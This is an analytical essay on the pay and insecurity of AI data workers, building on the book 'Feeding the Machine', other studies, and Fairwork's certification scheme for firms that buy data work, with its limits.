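Reviewers of *Feeding the Machine* mostly accepted its facts but disagreed about its politics. DeNoma (2024), in the book-trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, found that the authors proved their thesis "with convincing clarity". Kirkus Reviews thought the authors expected too much of unions and that many of their complaints were not particular to AI. Ethics Unwrapped admired the detail but suspected that many readers would find the book "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism".

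Kirkus has a point about AI, since Amazon would want fast warehouse workers even without machine learning. The authors would probably accept this, because they argue that AI production closely resembles older forms of industrial control. A more serious problem is that they apply one word, extraction, to both Mercy and Li. They acknowledge that the machine uses people "in different ways depending on their positions in global capitalism", but a theory that covers both a London engineer and a Nairobi moderator can't explain much about why one job is so much worse than the other.

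*Feeding the Machine* calls its portraits "snapshots", and eight of them can't show how common the conditions they describe are. Some details can be compared with other evidence, though. Sama's normal schedule in 2023 was 45 working hours a week. At $1.16 an hour, that would come to about $226 a month, while the lowest-paid Ugandan staff in the 2023 paper reported base pay of $167 to $215. So the annotator in the book doesn't seem to have been unusually badly paid. There is also more recent evidence of benching. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes a former moderator in Nairobi who repeatedly spent months on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food.

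Evidence from the United States also points to insecure data work, which complicates the account of where such work is found. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Both organisations campaign for these workers, and 160 people are a small sample of the American workforce.

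AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that conditions in the United States are similar to those in poorer countries. The waiting and insecurity are similar, but $15 an hour is about 13 times Anita's pay, a gap too large to be explained by differences in prices. The American results suggest that outsourcing makes data work insecure almost anywhere, while a country's poverty and lack of other jobs determine how little a company can pay.

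### How many workers are there?

The Oxford Internet Institute refers to a "global workforce of millions" in its description of the book but gives no source or method for the figure. Any count would depend heavily on who was included. The book covers warehouse workers and artists, for example, but the researchers' own typology of AI data work includes neither.

Even for data work in the narrow sense, the available numbers measure different things. If each of the 116 outsourcing firms that Fairwork identified had 4,000 data workers, the upper figure for Sama in East Africa, together they would employ 464,000 people. The list may be incomplete and some firms may be larger, but this suggests that a total in the millions probably has to include people on cloudwork platforms. Those platforms report registered accounts, and one person may have accounts on several of them or may have stopped working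 years ago. "Millions" is a plausible count of everyone who has done some data work, but not a reliable estimate of how many people make a living from it.

### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of outsourcing say that these jobs are better than what workers could otherwise get, and there is good evidence for this at Sama. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomised trial, run by MIT researchers from 2017 to 2020, in which people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than people who did not. This is much better evidence than Sama's own claim that its workers' earnings rose 3.6 times when they joined, which has no comparison group. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms also said Sama was one of the better employers, and some had used their wages to pay off debts or continue their education.

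*Feeding the Machine* doesn't deny any of this. Graham quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who said that not being exploited by capitalists at all was worse than being exploited by them. He thinks governments in poorer countries face a choice between "bad jobs or no jobs", and objects to an industry that gives them only those options. One Sama worker, who had lived on the street for two years, said they were glad to be there but wouldn't hesitate to leave for something better.

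The trial shows that a job at Sama raised people's incomes. It can't show whether Sama could have paid for overtime or given pregnant workers their leave without losing contracts, which is what the authors and the industry's defenders really disagree about. Better conditions in one country could lead to job losses there if clients choose where to send work based on labour costs. But if clients care enough about accuracy and experience to stay, suppliers can improve conditions more than they admit. The authors assume that work moves easily, but they don't measure how often it moves because of wages.

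### Posada and the Data Workers' Inquiry

Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, reached similar conclusions from a different part of the industry. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an excerpt from the book *Platform Extractivism*, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, and on web traffic and annotation instructions. One family had returned to Venezuela from Colombia after both parents lost their income in the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive, an annotation platform, and labelled street scenes on an old school computer until he had earned 18 cents. His father then tried it and made just over $2 on his first day.

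Soon the whole family was working. In December 2020, they earned $20 in one day from a task labelling objects in apartments. Within months that task had disappeared and pay for others had fallen sharply. By the summer of 2021, they could no longer make the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their money from Hive.

Posada agrees with the Oxford authors that AI companies profit from inequality with colonial roots, and his term "extractivism" is close to theirs. But his case shows the limits of explaining where the work goes by the English language and former British or American rule. Venezuelans became important to the industry because their economy had collapsed and the platforms paid in dollars. The family also had no manager to shout at them or put them on the bench. Their work stopped paying enough, and the children's labour is a kind of abuse that nobody would ever find by visiting an outsourcing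 firm's offices.

Data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany run the 19 inquiries that make up the Data Workers' Inquiry. They choose the questions, study their own workplaces with colleagues and publish the results as reports, films, comics or zines. Alexis Chávez, for example, examines how Amazon Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the platform. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan writes about drug dependency among moderators in Nairobi. Mophat Okinyi follows Kenyan workers after Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024.

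These projects support the book's account of low pay, sudden loss of work and psychological harm. They also cover matters that Fairwork's five principles can easily miss, such as the position of migrants and the use of workers to impersonate AI companions. But they are not a representative sample either, and workers who volunteer to investigate their employers may have worse experiences or stronger views than others. Several of the Kenyan inquiries also concern Sama. Because much of the evidence in both the projects and the book comes from this one company in Nairobi, their agreement is less independent than it appears.

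### Doctors, lawyers and other specialists

The book's explanation of low pay works best for tasks that many people can learn quickly. AI companies now also need expert knowledge. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports Posada's view that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. A client can't replace a cardiologist as easily as someone who draws boxes around cars, so specialists should be able to demand much higher pay. But they may still have no guaranteed hours and no say over how a company uses what they teach its models.

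Laura's chapter fits these workers better than Anita's. Like a voice artist, a lawyer who writes model answers may be helping to build a cheaper competitor. In the American survey, 52% of data workers thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own. If specialists become a large part of the workforce, the book's argument about companies absorbing human knowledge will hold up better than its argument about a global supply of cheap labour.

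### What the authors want to change

According to Seaton, the book's last chapter proposes stronger worker organisation, consumer pressure, regulation, worker-led industries and a different kind of capitalism. Workers would have to organise across borders, because a union in Kenya has little power if the client can move the work to the Philippines. Graham admits this is hard when the jobs are so easy to relocate.

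Consumers would need to know who made the product, but the industry's secrecy makes that difficult. Graham thinks individual choices have little power and wants universities, student groups and unions to attach conditions to what they buy. Worker-led firms would face the same price competition as Sama, so they would need clients willing to pay more or rules that stop others from undercutting them. A different kind of capitalism would require more political change than any labour standard can bring about.

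Regulation in rich countries best fits the book's diagnosis. An AI company can leave Kenya fairly easily but will not want to give up its European customers, so European supply-chain laws could protect workers wherever the company sends the work. Regulators would need to be able to trace suppliers and punish violations. Graham compares the task to the campaigns that made clothing brands answer for their factories. Those campaigns did not end sweatshops, but they showed that a brand could impose conditions on its suppliers. In July 2024 he said Fairwork would start asking companies that sell AI to do the same.

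## From public scores to certification, 2025 and 2026

Fairwork's scores put pressure on suppliers, but the suppliers' clients often decide how much time and money there is for the work. In 2025 Fairwork therefore began offering to certify lead firms, the companies that commission data work and can set terms for their suppliers.

These clients have a great deal of power, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), a study by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies. A single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a data-work company's revenue. In 2023, American workers training Google's AI model through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The next year Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 jobs among its direct employees. Google said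 it wanted to be more efficient. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but no score for Appen could have protected those workers from Google's decision.

Ratings also don't make labour standards part of a client's contracts with its suppliers. Unless contracts include these standards, Fairwork argued in *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), improvements "may remain partial or temporary". Fairwork's 2025 follow-up at Sama supports this.

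Fairwork also expected an EU law to create demand for certification. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies to look for and address abuses among their suppliers. Ayça Deniz Ergin, who worked on the scheme at Fairwork, called the directive "the fire behind our decision" in a March podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026).

Fairwork was advertising certification online by June 2025, in *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*. It later moved the scheme into a separate non-profit, Fairwork Certification, with Mark Graham as executive director. The non-profit's website gives no date for the move, but Ergin still described certification as part of the university project in March 2026, so the split probably came later that year.

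### How a lead firm gets certified

To be eligible for certification, a company must buy AI-related work from suppliers, know which suppliers do it, have enough leverage to make them cooperate, and let the certifier contact workers. Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* lists annotation, moderation, quality checks, transcription and some call-centre work as eligible, but not model development or running data centres.

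A certificate normally covers one defined project. If a company has ten annotation contracts and submits one, the assessment doesn't cover the other nine, and the company can't claim that they meet the standard. The certification mark has to state its scope, but customers who see the badge on a website may not read that statement.

The certifier uses the same three kinds of evidence as Fairwork's ratings (desk research, evidence from managers and evidence from workers), but it also questions the lead firm about how it buys and oversees the work. It then lets the company check the draft findings for factual errors and agrees a corrective action plan with deadlines. The certifier estimates that these stages take about five to nine months.

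The company can then receive the first certificate, Fairwork Onboard, which lasts 12 months. It can get this certificate while working conditions are still poor. For example, if a supplier pays its annotators less than the minimum wage, the lead firm can become Onboard by accepting that finding and signing a binding plan to fix it, before anyone's pay has gone up. To receive the higher certificate, Fairwork Endorsed, it has to carry out the plan, remedy the harm and show that workers are better off. Endorsed has no fixed end date but depends on continued progress.

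The lead firm pays a price that Fairwork quotes for each client, based partly on the number of suppliers and the countries involved. Audit reports stay confidential unless the client chooses to publish them, and the underlying data stays private even after certification unless both sides agree otherwise. The certifier will not proceed if a supplier denies it access, if anyone obstructs its contact with workers, or if the project is too narrow for a credible assessment. It can also suspend or revoke a certificate.

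Companies can instead buy a one-off audit. Fairwork Certification calls this a confidential assessment and reserves the Onboard badge for companies that commit to the full process. But a later version of Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, on the research programme's website, says audit-only clients can receive the badge too. The two bodies need to resolve this discrepancy, because under the later version a company could earn the badge without agreeing to a follow-up audit.

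### The new principles

Fairwork has revised its AI principles twice since 2023. The version in force from 10 November 2025 kept the five headings but made several requirements more specific. Paid working time now explicitly includes compulsory training, qualifying tests, wellbeing sessions and waiting that the worker can't control. Confidentiality agreements must not stop workers from reporting safety problems or organising.

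Since November 2025, stricter rules have also required employers to adopt extra safeguards for work involving traumatic content or refuse the work. Fairwork's suggested measures include limits on exposure, task rotation, counselling, and a right to move to other work without penalty.

Fairwork wrote the November 2025 version for employment relationships. The 2026 version, which Fairwork Certification uses, also covers cloudwork platforms. Pay must now reach the required level after workers have covered costs such as equipment and internet access, and platforms must prevent workers from spending excessive unpaid time searching for work. To earn the living-wage point, a platform must also ensure that pay doesn't consistently fall below a living wage when time spent searching and waiting is counted as work.

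Counting unpaid time can make a large difference to measured hourly pay. AI data workers in Fairwork's 2023 cloudwork survey earned an average of $2.15 an hour, but the figure would be roughly $2.90 if Fairwork counted only their paid time.

Platforms that pay by the task must also estimate how long each task takes a typical worker, using real completion times. If the minimum wage is $1.50 an hour and a task takes six minutes, the platform must pay at least 15 cents. It must also pay for time spent on corrections a client requests, unless the original work was clearly incomplete or fraudulent.

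The 2026 version is weaker in other places. Paid leave is compulsory only for employees, while platforms need to take "meaningful steps" towards social protection for the self-employed. The second representation point is also easier to earn. Where no union or similar body exists or has asked for recognition, Fairwork now accepts formal talks with outside worker organisations about what representation could look like. Platforms with scattered workers can now realistically earn the point, but a company can also get full marks for representation while its workers have no representatives.

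### Tinkogroup and the missing score

In March 2026 the research programme published an evaluation of Tinkogroup, a small Estonian data company. Its workforce is about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine, who typically work 30 to 40 hours a week. Tinkogroup sent them Fairwork's survey, and 23 replied. The researchers interviewed eight of those 23. They evaluated Tinkogroup as a supplier under the November 2025 principles, and the company did not pay for the evaluation.

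Workers earned an average of about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, roughly twice the legal minimum but below estimates of a living wage in their cities. Fairwork doesn't state which living wage figure it used, and its references are mostly news and advice articles. Its finding that many workers were under financial strain is therefore more useful than its comparison of their pay with a living wage.

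Tinkogroup made 15 changes during the evaluation. It removed a 10% annual cap on pay rises, set up a complaints process for harassment, and gave workers a right to refuse high-risk tasks. Most of the changes were new policies or contract clauses, and some were weak. Contractors can now ask for a review of their employment status after three years, for example, but the company doesn't have to agree and can withdraw the policy at any time. New workers still spent their first two months without a written contract. Tinkogroup also deleted a clause from one document that let it dismiss workers "for any reason", but left the clause in another.

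Fairwork gave no score for Tinkogroup. It wrote in the same document both that it reports scores publicly and that a final report need not disclose the score. Readers can still make a good guess, because Fairwork attached recommendations to six of the ten thresholds. If Tinkogroup met the other four, it scored 4 out of 10, including both points for management. Those two points would be generous, since Tinkogroup's policies on harassment and workers' data were at most a few months old, and Fairwork had given Sama no management points for similarly new policies.

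Leaving out the score also weakens Fairwork's explanation of how ratings work. Fairwork's *Impact* argues that many consumers will choose the more ethical company if they can compare scores, and that this puts pressure on the others. Public scores also let people follow a company over time. Creative Words, a translation platform, became the first to score 10 out of 10 after making 14 changes in 2023, then dropped to 7 in the 2025 table. Without the numbers, few people would have noticed that it no longer met the full standard.

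Companies that would otherwise refuse may open their supply chains to researchers if the results stay confidential. A private report can be enough for a company that wants to find and fix problems, but workers, unions and competing suppliers can't use a report they never see. And if only companies with good results publish them, the public will get too favourable a picture of the industry.

### Can a paid certifier stay independent?

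Audits in other industries give good reason for doubt. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labour standard.

Experimental evidence also indicates that the way companies hire auditors affects what the auditors report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the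 limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new method of payment. Labour conditions are harder to measure than pollution, which probably makes the problem worse for a labour certifier because it leaves more room for lenient judgements.

Fairwork Certification is a non-profit with no commercial stake in any result. It never relies on a company's word alone, and it requires companies to promise not to retaliate against workers who speak to it. Anonymous testimony is a major advantage over inspections in which managers choose whom the auditor meets, because it could expose unpaid overtime even when the payroll records look legal.

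But these safeguards deal better with dishonest suppliers than with the certifier's own incentives. A non-profit still needs income, and companies may avoid a certifier that often refuses them. Fairwork would also be judging some of its own work. According to *Certification Pathways*, it helps companies design their remedies and trains their staff and suppliers, then returns to assess the results. Fairwork Certification could reduce both conflicts by publishing every decision, including refusals, and having a separate organisation do the follow-up audits.

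Fairwork Certification's website names no certified lead firm, so nobody can yet tell how the scheme works in practice. In March 2026 Ergin said Fairwork was "in conversation" with many potential companies, and her colleague Ashly Jiju reported interest from several continents. The site's two case studies are Sama and Humans in the Loop, both suppliers from the earlier research. Sama is an awkward choice because Fairwork couldn't confirm many of its promises.

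Certification also gives a lead firm little reason to stay with a supplier. If the firm ends a project early, it may lose that project's certificate, but it no longer needs it.

### Where the 16 million comes from

Fairwork Certification's website claims more than 16 million "workers whose conditions improved". The number covers the whole research programme, which has rated ride-hailing, delivery and other platforms in 41 countries, so most of these workers probably do not do AI data work.

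In the version of *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* that was online in June 2025, Fairwork claimed 321 changes that had improved conditions for more than one million workers. By 2026 it claimed 443 changes, an increase of 38%, but about sixteen times as many workers. A new way of counting seems the more likely explanation for the jump in workers, though a few very large platforms could account for some of it.

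The site also refers to more than 440 "verified improvements delivered". On its Impact page, the research programme says only that 88 companies "have agreed to make" 443 changes. The follow-up at Sama showed that agreeing to a change is not the same as making it.

Fairwork's 2025 cloudwork estimate counted everyone registered on the platforms that had made changes. If the certifier used the same method, its total of 16 million is the number of people who worked for or had registered with companies that agreed to at least one change. Some of them certainly benefited, but a driver who never appeals a decision gains little from a better appeals process. The certification site calls its figures "illustrative", and they don't measure how many people's working lives improved.

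### Changing the law

The European directive could do more than certification because companies would have to comply, but the EU has narrowed and delayed it. In March 2026 Ergin expected it to take effect that year, though under amendments EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, companies won't have to comply until July 2029. The directive will apply to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It will also apply to companies from outside the EU with €1.5 billion in turnover within it.

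As SOMO points out, the weaker directive will still cover Big Tech. Google and Meta will have to look for abuses among their data-work suppliers, but many smaller AI companies won't. The changes also weaken Fairwork's case for buying certification to prepare for the law, since companies now have almost three years before they need to comply, and smaller ones may never have to.

The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue a company for damages, leaving this to national law. This makes it less certain whether moderators in Nairobi can sue in Europe, and they could find it harder to sue in Kenya if it passes its draft law on outsourcing firms' liability. SOMO fears a "race to the bottom" in which governments weaken labour protections to attract this work, and cites Kenya as an example.

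Members of the International Labour Organization decided in 2025 to aim for a convention on platform work, which would bind only the countries that ratify it. They scheduled the second round of negotiations for June 2026. A convention could help people on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom employment law often leaves out. It would do less for employees of outsourcing firms such as Sama, whose main problem is that companies ignore or work around the rights they already have.

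### Clients and workers

SOMO wants the largest technology companies to accept responsibility for data workers, however they are hired. These companies already check some suppliers, but often for things other than working conditions. Amazon screens the annotation companies in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it also checks how they treat workers. Microsoft has done more. It commissioned or carried out a human rights assessment that identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks in its AI supply chain. SOMO says outsiders can't tell whether such efforts make a difference, because the companies disclose so little about their suppliers.

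Some clients now own part of their suppliers. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, quickly cut ties, and a month later Scale announced that it would lay off 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that it remained independent and that no evidence linked Meta's investment to workers' earnings or opportunities. Still, Meta cannot easily deny responsibility for working conditions at a supplier when it owns almost half of the company.

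SOMO doubts that voluntary corporate action will be enough and expects progress to depend on pressure from workers, unions and campaigners. A new initiative, Data Workers United, is trying to organise that pressure across borders. Dachwitz reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026) that more than a hundred people joined its online launch in late November 2026. The Distributed AI Research Institute and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit, support the initiative alongside data workers from countries including Kenya, Brazil and Argentina.

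At the launch, one participant asked how to organise where no community existed yet, especially since confidentiality clauses often stop workers from discussing their jobs. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised them to start talking to others and gathering information. Over the next two years, the initiative plans to offer training, connect workers and support labour disputes. It hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

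Data Workers United can cite works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, the first strikes by content moderators in Spain, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association. But organising in one place can't stop a client from leaving. Meta cut ties with Sama in April 2026 after a long campaign of organising and lawsuits by Kenyan moderators. Jacobin's *Big Tech’s Cross-Border Abuses Demand an International Response* (2026) treats this as a reason for workers to act internationally. Data Workers United has the right aim, but it is only weeks old, and its money comes from the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. It will need many more members before it can make a company like Meta negotiate.
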